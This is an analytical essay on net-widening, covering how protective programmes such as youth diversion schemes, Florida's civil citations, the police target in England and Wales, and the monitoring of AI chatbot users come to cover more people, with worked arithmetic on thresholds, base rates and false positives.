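# Net-widening in AI safety monitoring: how protective programmes come to cover more people, and what has limited them

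## What net-widening is and how to tell whether it has happened

In criminology, net-widening means that a programme meant to reduce control or protect people increases the number of people under control or supervision. The standard example comes from youth justice, where a counselling scheme gives police officers a third option besides arresting a teenager or letting the teenager go. If officers use the scheme for teenagers they would otherwise have arrested, fewer young people go to court and nobody new comes under supervision. The net widens when officers use it for teenagers they would otherwise have sent home with a warning, because those teenagers are now supervised.

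Criminologists developed the idea of net-widening in the 1970s and 1980s, when governments in Britain and North America were looking for alternatives to prisons and courts. It is now also relevant to systems that monitor large populations for signs of danger. Banks look for money launderers among their customers, schools scan pupils' messages, and AI companies run software over chatbot conversations to find users who may hurt themselves or someone else. The people who run these systems mostly mean to protect others, but it is hard to tell whether they also widen the net, partly because criminologists designed their main test for a different kind of programme.

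### Wider, stronger and different nets

The best-known account of net-widening is by the sociologist Stanley Cohen. *The Punitive City* (Cohen, 1979) examined the hostels, treatment schemes and community sentences that reformers in Britain and the United States had promoted as replacements for institutions. Cohen argued that these programmes had increased the intervention directed at people already in the system, which he called "thinning the mesh", and had "probably" also brought more people into it, which he called "widening the net". He admitted that the statistics were hard to interpret.

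His explanation centres on diversion, which means dealing with a suspected offender outside the formal process of arrest and court. Police officers had always diverted young people informally, by dropping a charge or giving a warning, and the great majority of encounters ended that way. Cohen pointed out that a formal programme could replace release as easily as prosecution. Because so many more young people were released than prosecuted, even a small share of those who would have been released could fill a programme. A programme's mildness made this more likely, because a judge who is reluctant either to lock up a difficult child or to send the child home with no follow-up has every reason to welcome something in between.

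Cohen also noted centres aimed at "pre-delinquents" and other high-risk groups, where staff no longer had to establish that anyone had broken a law. He mentions them only in passing, but they come closest to present-day monitoring, in which software selects people for what they might do.

Austin and Krisberg (1981), in *Wider, Stronger, and Different Nets*, extended the argument to six reform movements in American criminal justice and blamed organisational dynamics for distorting each one. They argued that diversion strengthened the existing net and created new ones, because agencies turned informal habits into formal procedures and invented new procedures. Austin and Krisberg also described relabelling. "Status offenders" are young people whose conduct, such as truancy, is an offence only because of their age. When reformers tried to get them out of custody, officials redefined some of them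 as delinquents and detained them anyway.

Cohen settled on three categories in his 1985 book, *Visions of Social Control*. The University of Oslo's lecture slides *Stanley Cohen Visions of Social Control* (2009) quote a summary of them by the criminologist Maeve McMahon. Nets become wider when more people enter the system, many of whom the authorities would previously have left alone. They become stronger (Cohen's word is "denser") when the treatment of people under control grows more intrusive. A different net appears when a new agency or service takes on control and adds to the existing ones instead of replacing them. These changes can occur separately. For example, a probation service that puts ankle tags on its existing clients strengthens its net without widening it. If a charity takes over all the clients of a service that then closes, none of the three changes has occurred.

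Net-widening can also be delayed, as when a court suspends a prison term for someone who would otherwise have received a milder sentence, then sends them to prison for breaking a condition. Frase (2019) distinguishes a narrow definition of net-widening, which covers only people who reach prison this way, from a broader one that also covers people whose suspended sentence replaced something less severe. The definition used affects the count, since most people under a light measure may never suffer the heavier one it can lead to.

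None of this shows that net-widening is inevitable. Cohen thought that some programmes were genuine alternatives and that offenders might well prefer them. In *Net-Widening*, McMahon (1990) criticised key studies for documenting imprisonment trends only in part.

### Other reasons for the numbers to rise

Function creep is the use of a system or its data for purposes other than the one that justified it. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it more strictly, as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. An essay from the AI Now Institute objects that repurposing is normal for algorithmic systems, so it is misleading to treat it as an exception. On either view, function creep is a change in purpose, whereas net-widening is an increase in the number of people under supervision. If a school scans messages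 for signs of suicide and later searches the same messages for cheating, function creep has occurred even though the school scans the same pupils. The net also widens if the search for cheating puts pupils under supervision whom the suicide scan did not.

A threshold is the score or level of evidence that triggers a flag, a restriction or a referral. A flag is an automated mark on content or an account as possibly harmful, made before any person has judged it. A referral passes a named person's case to the police or another outside body. Lowering the threshold can widen a net, and this is easy to overlook because nobody has to announce a new programme. A net can also widen while the threshold stays the same. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) describes a system that monitors 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited or payments made. An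 innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching a suspicious pattern on any one attribute, and the system flags anyone with 15 or more matches. An innocent person is extremely unlikely to match 15 attributes named in advance, but any 15 count, so the rule produces about 226 false alerts in a city of a million innocent people. By the same formula, lowering the threshold to 12 matches would produce about 5,450. Keeping it at 15 but monitoring 1,200 attributes would produce about 1,400.

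Referrals can also rise because a service has more users. Suppose a service grows from 100 million to 200 million users while its referrals to the police rise from 1,000 to 3,000 a year. At the old rate of ten per million, 200 million users would produce 2,000 referrals, which leaves 1,000 to explain. Even these may not be net-widening, since dangerous conduct may have become more common. According to the Oslo slides, Cohen conceded that control systems may have expanded partly because more cases were coming in.

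### The substitution test

To show net-widening, then, an analyst has to estimate what would have happened to the same people without the programme. The substitution test checks whether a new measure replaced harsher ones or fell on people whom the authorities would have left alone. In its simplest form it needs two numbers. If a programme takes D people, and formal cases fall by R because of it, then, other things equal,

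widening share = 1 − R/D

With 1,000 people diverted and 700 fewer arrests, the share of participants who would otherwise have stayed out of the system is 1 − 700/1,000, or 30% (about 300 people). The share would be zero if arrests had fallen by 1,000, and 100% if they had not fallen at all.

Most of the difficulty is in estimating R, the fall in arrests compared with what would have happened without the programme. Last year's figure is often a poor guide to that. Suppose arrests were already declining and would have dropped by 200 without the programme. Then the programme caused only 500 of the 700 fewer arrests, and the widening share is 50%. If arrests would instead have risen by 100, R is 800 and the share is 20%. The analyst has to hold constant, or adjust for, the amount of offending, the size of the population at risk, the number of officers and their instructions, and the rules for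 recording an arrest. Comparison with a similar area that has no programme helps, if one exists. D and R also have to be in the same units, because one teenager can account for three arrests. People who fail the programme and later go to court should be included in the count.

Even a sound estimate of net-widening measures only how many more people a programme covers, not how much more intensively it treats them. Cohen cites a survey of eleven Californian projects in which just 51% of clients had truly left the system. The other 49% had received more processing than they otherwise would have. That figure mixes a wider net with a stronger one, because it counts a boy whom the police would have released in the same way as one who would have had a lighter form of supervision.

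A rougher version of the comparison uses national data. Aebi, Delgrande and Marguet (2015), in *Have community sanctions and measures widened the net*, tested whether community sanctions in Europe had replaced prison or added to it between 1990 and 2010, and found that the numbers of people in prison and on community sanctions had both grown. This is evidence against large-scale substitution, but it does not show how many people on community sanctions would otherwise have gone free, since courts may have had more offenders to sentence.

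### Three questions for protective monitoring

The test suits diversion because diversion is meant to reduce arrests or the number of people in custody, and it can fail to do so. Protective monitoring usually has no such aim. People who install software to detect suicidal messages don't expect it to replace an older, harsher measure, so R is zero from the outset and the formula gives a widening share of 100%, whether the scheme saves many lives or only frightens people. The formula does work when there is a harsher measure to compare with, as when a company that used to close suspicious accounts now restricts some of their features instead.

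To tell whether a net has widened, it is more useful to ask who has become newly visible, to whom, and with what consequence. Several counts are needed to establish who is visible. Imagine a service whose software scans 100 million users and flags 100,000 of them, whose staff read the messages of 10,000, and which refers 100 to the police. Reporting only the 100 million or only the 100 would be misleading. It also matters whether users are visible to software, to an employee, or to a parent, head teacher or police officer. The consequence may be nothing, a helpline number on the screen, or a visit from the police. *Between 988 and 911*, a Social Science Research Council notice of a policy report on chatbot users who appear to be planning violence, describes a framework that makes similar distinctions. It separates intervention by the provider from reporting to the government, and reserves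 referrals for credible, specific and imminent threats that a person has reviewed.

A wider net may also be the right result. *Timely Intervention or Trapping Minnows?*, a study of Australian programmes that send drug offenders to treatment, concludes that net-widening may be a threat from a criminal justice perspective but a benefit from a health perspective. It recommends that planners assess the likely widening before a programme starts and monitor it afterwards. For monitoring systems, that assessment has to include the people a narrower net would have missed and the harm they went on to do or suffer.

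### One dangerous user in a million

How many harmless people a monitoring system flags depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the monitored population that has the property the system is meant to detect. In an invented example, a service has a billion users, 1,000 of whom (one in a million) are dangerous. Its software flags 90% of the dangerous users and only 0.1% of everyone else, which would be a very good detector. The company then loosens the threshold, and the software flags 95% of the dangerous users and 0.5% of everyone else.

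| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users flagged | 900 | 950 |
| Dangerous users missed | 100 | 50 |
| Harmless users flagged | about 1 million | about 5 million |
| Precision | about 0.09% | about 0.02% |

Precision is the share of flagged people who are actually dangerous. At the strict threshold it is about one in 1,100. Loosening the threshold adds 50 true flags and about four million false ones, or about 80,000 harmless people for each additional dangerous one.

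*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026), a paper on tools that predict violence by defendants awaiting trial, states the general rule using the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a tool flags a true case divided by the chance that it flags a false one. Multiplying the base-rate odds by this ratio gives the odds that a flag is right. The strict threshold has a ratio of 900, but it would need a ratio of about a million for half its flags to be right. Pollanen also proves that rescaling the scores does not help, because it leaves people in the same order of risk.

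Heavier surveillance can itself lower precision. Pollanen models two groups that commit violent offences at the same 3% rate, with a tool that counts recorded risk markers. People who will never offend collect more markers in the more heavily policed group. In his worked example, precision is 64% for the less policed group and 11% for the other. The model is simplified and the size of the gap depends on its assumptions, but the direction of the effect matters for any programme that selects people using its own records.

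Low precision can be acceptable, depending on what a flag triggers. If a flag only puts a helpline number on the screen, 80,000 needless displays may be acceptable to reach one more person in danger, but hardly anyone would accept 80,000 needless police visits. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) similarly argues that more false alarms can be justified when an alarm prompts a callback before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call. It adds that checking only at such high-value moments raises the effective base rate, and therefore precision.

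Most companies would answer that a person looks at the flags before anything serious happens. Review can remove most false flags, because people are good at spotting a novelist's murder scene or a song lyric, but it does not undo the effect of loosening the threshold. If reviewers recognise 90% of the dangerous users who reach them and wrongly pass on 1% of the harmless ones, 810 dangerous and about 10,000 harmless users remain after review of the strict flags. Precision rises from 0.09% to about 7.5%, and some 990,000 harmless users are spared any further consequence. With the loose threshold, the same reviewers would pass on 45 more dangerous users and 40,000 more harmless ones.

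The arithmetic also assumes, optimistically, that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the software's. Both may misread the same ambiguous sentence, and Pollanen's limit applies to human judgment as much as to software. The number of flags is a further problem. At five minutes a flag, the strict threshold would occupy about 46 full-time reviewers for a year and the loose one about 230. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) raises the same concern about European screening of air passengers, which relies on officials to check individual travellers manually and might not cope with false-positive rates above 10%.

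Reviewers cannot find the 100 dangerous users whom the software never flagged, and in this example they dismiss another 90. The people they clear still lose privacy, because a stranger has to read a message before judging it harmless.

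## Youth diversion in the United States, from the 1970s to Florida's civil citations

Youth diversion spread across the United States after 1967, when a presidential commission urged the states to keep most young offenders out of juvenile court. Stafford (2016), in *New Call for Assessing the Effects of 21st Century Juvenile Diversion*, traces the commission to rising delinquency, social unrest and growing distrust of government. Its members blamed delinquency on poverty, inequality and lack of opportunity, then turned on the juvenile court itself. They wanted formal sanctions "only as a last resort", in a passage quoted by Saul (1981), in *Do Juvenile Diversion Programs Widen the Net of Social Control?*

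Much of the case against the juvenile court came from labelling theory, which holds that treating teenagers as delinquents can lead them to offend more, because they accept the label or because the police watch them more closely afterwards. Critics also complained that probation officers were overloaded and that children in institutions lacked the legal protections adults had. In 1974 Congress made diversion federal policy. Much of the money came from a federal agency, the Law Enforcement Assistance Administration. The encyclopedia entry *Pretrial Diversion* describes the agency's grants as almost synonymous with innovation in criminal justice until the programme ended in 1980.

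Some critics thought the only true form of diversion was simply letting more teenagers go, but Saul notes that this was extremely rare. The grants paid for services such as counselling, and programmes that offered services needed people to attend them.

### Who would have gone home anyway

The criminologist Thomas Blomberg published one of the earliest demonstrations of net-widening in 1977. He studied a suburban Californian court whose diversion programme offered family counselling. He used earlier court figures to estimate how many young people would have been under some form of control without the programme, then compared this estimate with the actual number under formal supervision, informal supervision or diversion. Saul reports that the actual number was 2.4% higher.

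The programme also required parents and siblings to attend counselling, and relatives who did not respond well could face consequences of their own (Nadel, Bales and Pesta, 2019, *An Assessment of the Effectiveness of Civil Citation as an Alternative to Arrest*). The number of young people under control rose by 17% if each family had one sibling, and by 32% if each had two.

Blomberg assumed the number of siblings, so the larger percentages are only illustrations, but they give a rough idea of the programme's size. If one sibling for each referred child adds about 15 percentage points, the referred children must have equalled about 15% of the number of children expected to be under control. Only 2.4 points of that was growth, so about five in six of the referred children would have been under some kind of court supervision anyway, and most of the widening came from their siblings. Many of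 the five in six may still have received more intervention than before, since Blomberg found that court officials deliberately used the programme to extend informal probation instead of replacing formal court cases.

Saul's own study has a stronger design. He evaluated the Adolescent Diversion Project, which took referrals from a juvenile court in a Midwestern county from late 1976. Its designers intended it to avoid net-widening. Court officials called intake referees could refer only young people who had admitted an offence and whose cases they would not otherwise have dismissed. The project then randomly assigned these young people to two groups. One group worked with a volunteer, usually a college student, for 18 weeks. The control group went back to the referee, who had to deal with them in some other way.

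With random assignment, the substitution test needs little guesswork, because the control group shows what happens to similar young people without the programme. Saul could trace 60 control cases. Referees dismissed 22 of them (37%), put 23 (38%) on informal probation and sent only 15 (25%) to a formal hearing. If the referees had followed the eligibility rule, they would have dismissed none. With so few cases, the 37% has a margin of error of about 12 points, but even at the low end, about a quarter of the project's clients would otherwise have had their cases dismissed.

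The 38% on informal probation are harder to classify. They would have been supervised anyway, usually with a review after 30 to 90 days, so the project didn't widen the net by taking similar teenagers. But it may have strengthened the net, since 18 weeks with a volunteer is arguably more intrusive than informal probation.

Saul also breaks down the results of a California Youth Authority evaluation that compared the clients of nine programmes with similar young people. It classed 51% of clients as truly diverted, the same share as in the survey that Cohen cited. That figure combines the comparison cases that the police sent to court intake (31%), those the court put on informal probation (7%) and those in which it began formal proceedings (13%). The other 49% were cases that the police released (14%), that the court dismissed (7%) or that came from schools, families or other sources outside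 the justice system (28%). Saul points out that the court may later have dismissed many of the 31% too, so 51% is probably too high.

### Why programmes filled up with minor cases

One reason is that officers use a sanction more readily when it takes less effort. Mears, Kuch and colleagues (2016), in *Juvenile Court and Contemporary Diversion*, point out that a police officer who would have to take a teenager to court over a trivial offence may settle for a warning. If the officer can issue a citation on the spot, there is much less reason to choose a warning. They also report that about 80% of police encounters with young people end without an arrest or a referral to court, so, as Cohen argued, a small share of those releases can fill a programme. For example, if officers would have arrested 20 of 100 teenagers and released the other 80, diverting half of the first group and one in eight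 of the second gives the programme 20 clients, 10 of whom would otherwise have been released.

Agencies also had their own reasons to find clients. Blomberg noted that justice agencies received funding according to the number of client contacts or units of work. A court that diverted its cases as intended would have had less and less to do. Saul quotes three psychologists who thought in 1979 that officials would see this as a path to "self-annihilation". Mears and colleagues write that the private companies that run many diversion programmes have a similar interest, and may lobby to extend the programmes to cases that courts used to dismiss.

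Taking minor offenders can also make a diversion programme look successful. Macallair and Roche (2001), in *Widening the Net in Juvenile Justice and the Dangers of Prevention and Early Intervention*, report that almost 70% of young people who are arrested once are never arrested again. A programme that took only young people with one arrest could therefore report a success rate of almost 70% without having any effect. In the 1970s, the criminologist Malcolm Klein and his colleagues interviewed officers about 35 police diversion programmes and found that the officers preferred to refer young, cooperative children who had committed minor offences and were unlikely to be arrested again. The officers may have acted in good faith, since many people in juvenile justice thought that early help prevented crime. If they were right, it made sense to offer help before a child got into serious trouble.

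Diversion can also lead to harsher treatment than the original offence would have. A teenager in a programme has usually had to admit guilt, is watched more closely, and may end up in court for missing appointments, whereas one whom an officer sends home with a warning has no conditions to break. In Florida's citation scheme, 31,624 of 38,964 young people completed their programme. The other 19%, about 7,300, could be arrested for the original offence. Any of them whom an officer would otherwise have released were worse off because of the scheme.

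### Florida's civil citations

Florida is a large test of whether this pattern still held decades later. Under a state law that took effect in July 2011, a police officer who catches a young person committing a minor offence can arrest them, warn them or issue a civil citation. A teenager who accepts a citation admits guilt and reports to a coordinator, who assigns community service, counselling or something similar. Those who finish have no arrest record. Some counties had run similar schemes for years, but their officers arrested the teenager first and diverted the case afterwards.

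The law limited citations to non-serious misdemeanours by young people with no earlier offences. Officers therefore could not cite an offender's brother or sister who had done nothing, which was the kind of expansion Blomberg found. But they could still cite young people who would otherwise have been let off with a warning, since police are most likely to warn first-time minor offenders. Misdemeanours in Florida include disrupting a school function and dodging a transit fare. In 2015 the legislature allowed up to three citations per person.

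In *Civil Citation*, Nadel, Pesta and colleagues (2018) tested whether officers had used citations in place of arrests or in place of warnings. They examined first-time misdemeanour cases in all 67 counties from January 2002 to July 2016, a total of 437,449 according to the 2019 report. For each county, they tracked monthly arrests and monthly total entries, meaning arrests plus citations. If citations replace arrests, arrests fall and total entries stay about the same. If citations replace warnings, total entries rise while arrests stay level or fall only slightly.

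They used an interrupted time series, which fits a line to the months before a change and checks whether the later months depart from it. In simplified form, the model for each county is

monthly count = a + b × (months since January 2002) + c × (0 before the launch, 1 after) + d × (months since the launch) + error

Here b is the existing trend, c is the immediate jump when the scheme starts, and d is the change in trend afterwards. Because the model accounts for the existing trend, a county where juvenile crime was already falling does not automatically count as a success.

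In a summary of the article, Nadel and colleagues report that seven counties showed signs of net-widening in the first month, while the scheme worked as intended in 13. In the long run, one county showed net-widening, nine showed lasting replacement of arrests, and the rest showed neither. The 2019 report counts six counties with first-month widening and gives estimates for each county, which vary widely.

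| County | Arrests, immediate change | Total entries, immediate change | Arrests, change in trend | Total entries, change in trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duval | −25.9* | +1.4 | +0.17 | −0.35 |
| Pinellas | −25.1* | +61.3* | +0.57* | +0.59 |
| Putnam | −2.4 | −0.2 | +0.03 | +0.13* |

The figures are young people per month, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change. In Duval County (Jacksonville), citations replaced arrests almost one for one. In Pinellas County, arrests fell by 25 a month but total entries rose by 61, so citations must have risen by about 86. By the substitution formula, about 71% of those extra citations went to young people the police would not have arrested. However, Pinellas had run a citation scheme since 1996, and part of the increase may come from a change in how the county recorded cases.

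Putnam, a small county, is the only one the researchers classify as long-term widening. Its arrests dipped in July 2011 and then continued on their previous trend, while its total entries, which had been falling, stopped falling. Citations account for the difference between total entries and arrests, so officers seem to have been using citations in addition to arrests. The evidence is weak, because Putnam averaged about two citations a month, and with 67 counties and a 5% significance level, one or two would be expected to show a significant upward turn by chance.

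On the other hand, the count of one county with lasting widening may be too low. The 2019 report treats the first-month widening in six other counties as short-lived because total entries there did not keep rising. But in this kind of model, an immediate jump is a lasting change of level unless a later decline cancels it. Only Hernando and DeSoto had a significant later decline in total entries. In the other four, including Pinellas, the estimates do not clearly show that the increase was reversed. Counting those four with Putnam would make five counties with lasting widening. By the same reasoning, some of the scheme's 13 early successes may have lasted longer than the official count of nine suggests.

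Florida's good record is also partly due to how little many counties used citations. Seven had not adopted the scheme by July 2016, and 22 averaged fewer than one citation a month. Miami-Dade cited 90% of the eligible young people who entered the system, while Polk cited none. After the law took effect, police statewide made 71,663 arrests of eligible juveniles and issued 41,297 citations. A rarely used scheme cannot widen the net much, and a statistical test would probably miss any widening in a county with only a handful of cases a month.

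Nadel and colleagues found that the scheme was more likely to succeed in counties that were urban, had more crime and were better off economically, and in those that had adopted citations before 2011. Incentives may also have mattered, because the state's declared aim was to reduce juvenile arrests and its juvenile justice department published local arrest and citation rates. A police force that issued citations without cutting arrests would not have looked successful.

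About 15% of young people who completed a citation programme were arrested again, compared with 28% of eligible young people whom the police had arrested instead. The comparison excludes everyone who failed the programme. The citation group's rate would also be lower if it included low-risk teenagers who would otherwise have received a warning. In a smaller sample with risk assessments, the differences at six months, one year and three years were not significant.

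### The dispute over the concept

By the early 1980s many criminologists had concluded that diversion had backfired. Lemert (1981), in *Diversion in Juvenile Justice*, argued that it had given the police and the justice system more control over juveniles. This judgement carried some weight because Lemert had helped develop the labelling theory behind diversion. However, Esbensen (1984), in *Net Widening? Yes and No*, examined processing rates and found that diversion did channel young people out of the system. That year, defenders of diversion also complained that "widening the net" had become a catchphrase its critics used to recognise one another.

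A 1987 reply to Cohen questioned whether widening was a failure. Cohen had treated it as the unintended result of a broad movement whose members shared goals. The reply argued that these members had never agreed on what the alternatives were for. A few writers, mostly academics, wanted less control, but some people who ran the programmes started from premises that led directly to more.

The history of diversion gives this argument some support. Mears and colleagues write that the federal government promoted diversion in the 1960s partly to avoid the stigma of court and partly to keep courts from dismissing minor cases for lack of resources. These aims conflict whenever a minor offender would otherwise have gone home, because bringing that person into a programme is a mistake under the first aim but the programme's purpose under the second.

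In 1990, McMahon objected to both the evidence for net-widening and the political conclusion people drew from it. She re-examined several key studies and found that they had blurred basic differences between prison and probation data. She also argued that critical criminologists had extended the old claim that "nothing works" from rehabilitating offenders to reforming the justice system. If every alternative to prison only widens the net, there is little reason to try one. According to slides by the criminologist McNeill, in *Sustainable Supervision*, she also had a more practical worry that officials could use the idea to justify building prisons.

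Evidence from Australia supports her view that widening is not inevitable. Prichard (2010), in *Net-widening and the diversion of young people from court*, analysed more than 50,000 Tasmanian police records from 1991 to 2002. Court appearances fell markedly, diversions rose to match, and he found no evidence of net-widening. But detention orders increased significantly, so courts may have treated some of the young people who still came before them more harshly. Saul describes an earlier study that found the opposite in South Australia. Panels meant to keep children out of court barely reduced court referrals, while the total number of children whom panels or courts dealt with grew considerably.

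More recent research suggests that some of the old pressures persist. For *Governmentality, net widening and the potential unintended consequences of pre-arrest diversion efforts*, Schaible and Gant (2026) spent more than five years observing and interviewing at five sites in the western United States. The programmes there offer a case manager instead of jail to people suspected of low-level offences, often linked to drugs, mental illness or homelessness. Schaible and Gant conclude that demands for accountability and bureaucratic oversight can contribute to net-widening. This kind of fieldwork is good at showing how widening happens inside an organisation, but it cannot measure how many people the widening affects.

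Net-widening is a common risk of diversion, but some programmes have avoided it. It was widespread in the American programmes that researchers evaluated in the 1970s, many of which took referrals from outside the justice system or relied on officials to predict what they would otherwise have done. It was much less visible in Florida and Tasmania. Part of this difference is due to methods, because Saul's control group could reveal individual teenagers who would have gone home, whereas the Florida study could detect widening only if it noticeably raised a county's total. If a county's arrests fell from 100 a month to 80 and the police issued 30 citations, a third of the citations would be net-widening, but total entries would rise by only 10%, which could easily be lost among ordinary monthly changes.

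A programme can also reach too many minor cases and too few serious ones. *Protect and Redirect*, a brief on good practice in juvenile diversion, warns that programmes still often take in young people who would otherwise receive a warning or a dismissal. But the Sentencing Project's *Diversion* (2022) argues that courts formally process far too many young people whom they could divert. Both can be true in the same county if officers cite teenagers they used to warn and keep arresting the rest. No one knows how often this happens across the United States, because there are no national data on diversion before arrest and a police warning may leave no record.

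## The police target that drew children into the justice system in England and Wales

Unlike the United States, England and Wales have a national record of the children whom the police bring into the justice system. A first-time entrant is a child aged 10 to 17 who receives a first conviction, caution, reprimand or final warning for a recordable offence, which mostly means one that can carry a prison sentence. Reprimands and final warnings were spoken warnings from a police officer that went on the child's record. The number of first-time entrants rose by about a quarter between 2003/04 and 2006/07, then fell by more than 80% in eight years. A government target for the police probably caused much of the rise, and its withdrawal probably contributed to the fall.

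### How the target worked

In 2002 the government wanted to close what it called the justice gap, the difference between the number of crimes the police recorded and the number that ended in a criminal justice outcome. It set a target for "offences brought to justice", which eventually required an increase from about 1.03 million a year to 1.25 million by 2007/08. Charges, cautions, reprimands, final warnings, cannabis warnings and penalty notices (fixed fines for minor disorder) all counted. A reprimand for breaking a window therefore counted as much towards the target as a charge for robbery.

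Tim Bateman, then at the crime-reduction charity Nacro, explained in *'Target practice'* (2008) where the extra offences had to come from. The police would charge an adult burglar with a long record with or without a target, so such cases could not raise the total. A force could try to solve more crimes, which is slow and expensive, or it could give formal sanctions in cases that officers used to settle informally. Those cases were mostly minor offences by people with little or no record, many of them children. Children also tend to offend in public places such as city centres, where they are easy to catch. The New Law Journal's *Perverse consequences of youth justice offensive* (2008) quoted Rod Morgan, a former chair of the Youth Justice Board, which oversees youth justice, as saying that the police were "picking low-hanging fruit".

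The police figures for violent crime support Bateman's account. In 2002/03 the police counted 54% of recorded violent offences as detected and gave a formal sanction for 36%, so they closed 18% without one. By 2006/07 they detected a slightly smaller share (51%) but gave a sanction for 46%, and closed only 5% without one. They were formally punishing people whose cases they would previously have dropped, rather than catching more violent offenders. But these figures cover adults as well as children, so they do not show how much of the change affected children.

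Bateman therefore predicted that, if the target was responsible, recorded offending would have risen most among people the police used to let off, such as younger children, girls and minor offenders. Between 2003 and 2006, detected indictable offences (the more serious kind) rose by 19% among under-18s but stayed roughly level among people aged 18 to 20. Children's summary offences, which are less serious, rose by 39%. Girls' indictable offences rose by 31%, much faster than boys', and newspapers blamed a "ladette" culture of binge drinking. Yet surveys in which young people reported their own offending showed no change between 2003 and 2005. Children's behaviour is unlikely to have got worse in just the groups where the police had most room to become stricter.

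The government disagreed. Baroness Scotland, then minister for criminal justice, called the target "a success" and said it was not to blame for arrests of young people for minor crimes, according to Children & Young People Now's *Government defends justice target despite service criticism*. The police met the target a year early, so it succeeded in its own terms.

### The rise and fall in the police records

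The fullest account of the numbers is *An analysis of trends in first time entrants to the youth justice system*, a study for the Ministry of Justice by Sutherland, Disley and colleagues (2017). They analysed police computer records of all 757,231 children who became first-time entrants between April 2003 and March 2013, and reviewed the policies that might have affected the numbers. The number of entrants peaked at 110,784 in 2006/07 and had fallen to 20,544 by 2014/15.

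The mix of children entering the system also changed. Between 2003/04 and the peak, entrants for summary offences rose by 44% and those for theft and handling stolen goods by 28%. By 2012/13 they had fallen by 77% and 83% respectively. The share of entrants who were girls fell from 32% in 2007/08 to 24% in 2012/13. The average age rose from 14.6 to 15.1 over the ten years, and the share whose first sanction was a court conviction rose from 10% in 2003/04 to 20% in 2011/12. These changes are consistent with the police first drawing in children who had done little wrong and later leaving such children out. Black children benefited less from the reversal, as their number fell by 66% from the peak while the number of white children fell by 76%.

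Reoffending is harder to interpret. Over the whole period, 79% of entrants committed no further proven offence within a year. The reoffending rate fell between 2006 and 2009, most steeply for 10- and 11-year-olds, then rose from 20% to 24% between 2009 and 2011. An official might have concluded from the fall that early intervention was working, and from the rise that the police had become too lenient.

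Both could have been wrong, because the police had changed which children they brought in. Suppose 100 children enter the system, 80 with a 15% chance of reoffending and 20 with a 45% chance. About 21 will reoffend. If the police then stop bringing in half of the lower-risk children, 60 enter and about 15 reoffend. The reoffending rate rises from 21% to 25%, although no child behaves differently. Sutherland and colleagues think something like this happened, but they cannot tell from their data how much of the change it explains.

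For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether entering the system harmed the extra children. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *The effectiveness of diverting children from the criminal justice system* (2025) cites a long-running Edinburgh study in which children known to the justice system were slower to stop offending than children who were not. That fits labelling theory, but the children known to the system may have been more troubled to begin with.

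### Why the numbers fell

In April 2008 the government revised the target to focus on serious offences, which children are less likely than adults to commit. It abolished the target in May 2010. After these changes, reprimanding a child for a minor theft did little to improve a force's performance.

Ministers also gave the police more discretion and a new aim of reducing the number of first-time entrants. In 2009 "triage" schemes started in 69 police custody suites, often with staff from the local youth offending team working in the police station. Children whose first offence scored one or two for gravity usually did restorative work, such as making amends to the victim. Those whose offence scored three, or who had been in trouble before, had an assessment first, and the police dealt formally with nearly everyone whose offence scored four or more. Community resolutions, which are informal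 agreements for low-level offences and leave no criminal record, became available nationally the same year.

It is hard to credit these changes with the fall, because it started before them. The quarterly figures peaked at 28,697 entrants in April to June 2007, at least nine months before the target was revised. Sutherland and colleagues suggest that some forces saw the change coming, or had already decided that too many children were entering the system for trivial offences. Morgan made a similar argument in May 2008. He pointed out that the number of children criminalised had risen by only 2% in 2006/07, and took this as a sign that people were "increasingly" resisting the target. A simpler possibility is that forces had much less reason to look for more offences, because in the year to June 2007 they brought 1.434 million to justice, well above the 1.25 million required. All three explanations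 are plausible, but nobody can tell which is right without records of how individual forces pursued the target.

Part of the decline probably reflects children committing less crime. Crime in England and Wales had been falling since the mid-1990s, and young people were drinking, smoking and taking drugs less. But a gradual improvement can't explain why entrants rose for several years and then dropped sharply, or why the drop was much steeper for children than for adults aged 18 to 21. Prevention programmes don't readily explain this pattern either. Sure Start, which supported families in poor areas, began in 1998, and schemes for children at risk of offending started from 2000 onwards. Sutherland and colleagues judged these programmes too small to have produced a change on this scale.

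Differences between police forces also suggest that police practice affected the number of first-time entrants. In 2004 Northumbria had 305 first-time entrants per 100,000 inhabitants and Northamptonshire had 71. By 2012 the figures were 53 and 59. Children in Northumbria may well have committed more crime in 2004, but it seems unlikely that they committed four times as much as children in Northamptonshire and then slightly less eight years later.

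Still, the end of the target cannot explain the whole fall. The growth rates in the study imply that there were about 88,000 entrants in 2003/04. If withdrawing the target had only undone the rise since then, the number would have fallen by about 22,000. It actually fell by about 90,000 by 2014/15. Some of the remaining 68,000 may also be due to the target, which was already in force in 2003/04, but most of it probably came from the new discretion, the aim of reducing entrants, and a drop in offending. Bateman expected the revision to do little, because the new police priorities still included anti-social behaviour. He was too pessimistic, and he later credited the end of the detection targets with contributing to the fall.

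### The children nobody counted

The number of first-time entrants has kept falling. *Youth Justice Statistics* (2026), the official annual release, gives just over 8,100 in the year to December 2024, the lowest on record. But a child who receives a community resolution does not count as a first-time entrant, so part of the fall could come from a change in how the police label outcomes.

By 2008 the Youth Justice Board had a target of its own, to cut first-time entrants by 5% from their 2005/06 level. A penalty notice helped with both targets, because it counted as an offence brought to justice but did not make the child an entrant. When the board announced that it had beaten its target, Morgan called the claim "smoke and mirrors", according to Straight Statistics' *Two ways of counting youth crime*. He was partly right, since the peak in entrants would have been higher with penalty notices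 included. But penalty notices for 16- and 17-year-olds also fell sharply after 2007, so a switch to penalty notices can't explain the fall in entrants.

Community resolutions and other informal outcomes are a more likely explanation for the recent fall in first-time entrants. About 28% of first-time entrants received a court sentence in 2014, compared with 59% in 2024. Total entrants fell from roughly 21,000 to 8,100, so court sentences fell by about a fifth while cautions fell by nearly four-fifths. *First time entrants (FTE) and Offender Histories* (2026) shows a similarly small decline in children convicted of a first indictable (more serious) offence, from about 4,200 in 2015 to 3,700 in 2025. So most of the recent fall is among children who would once have received a caution, and many of them probably now receive a less formal outcome.

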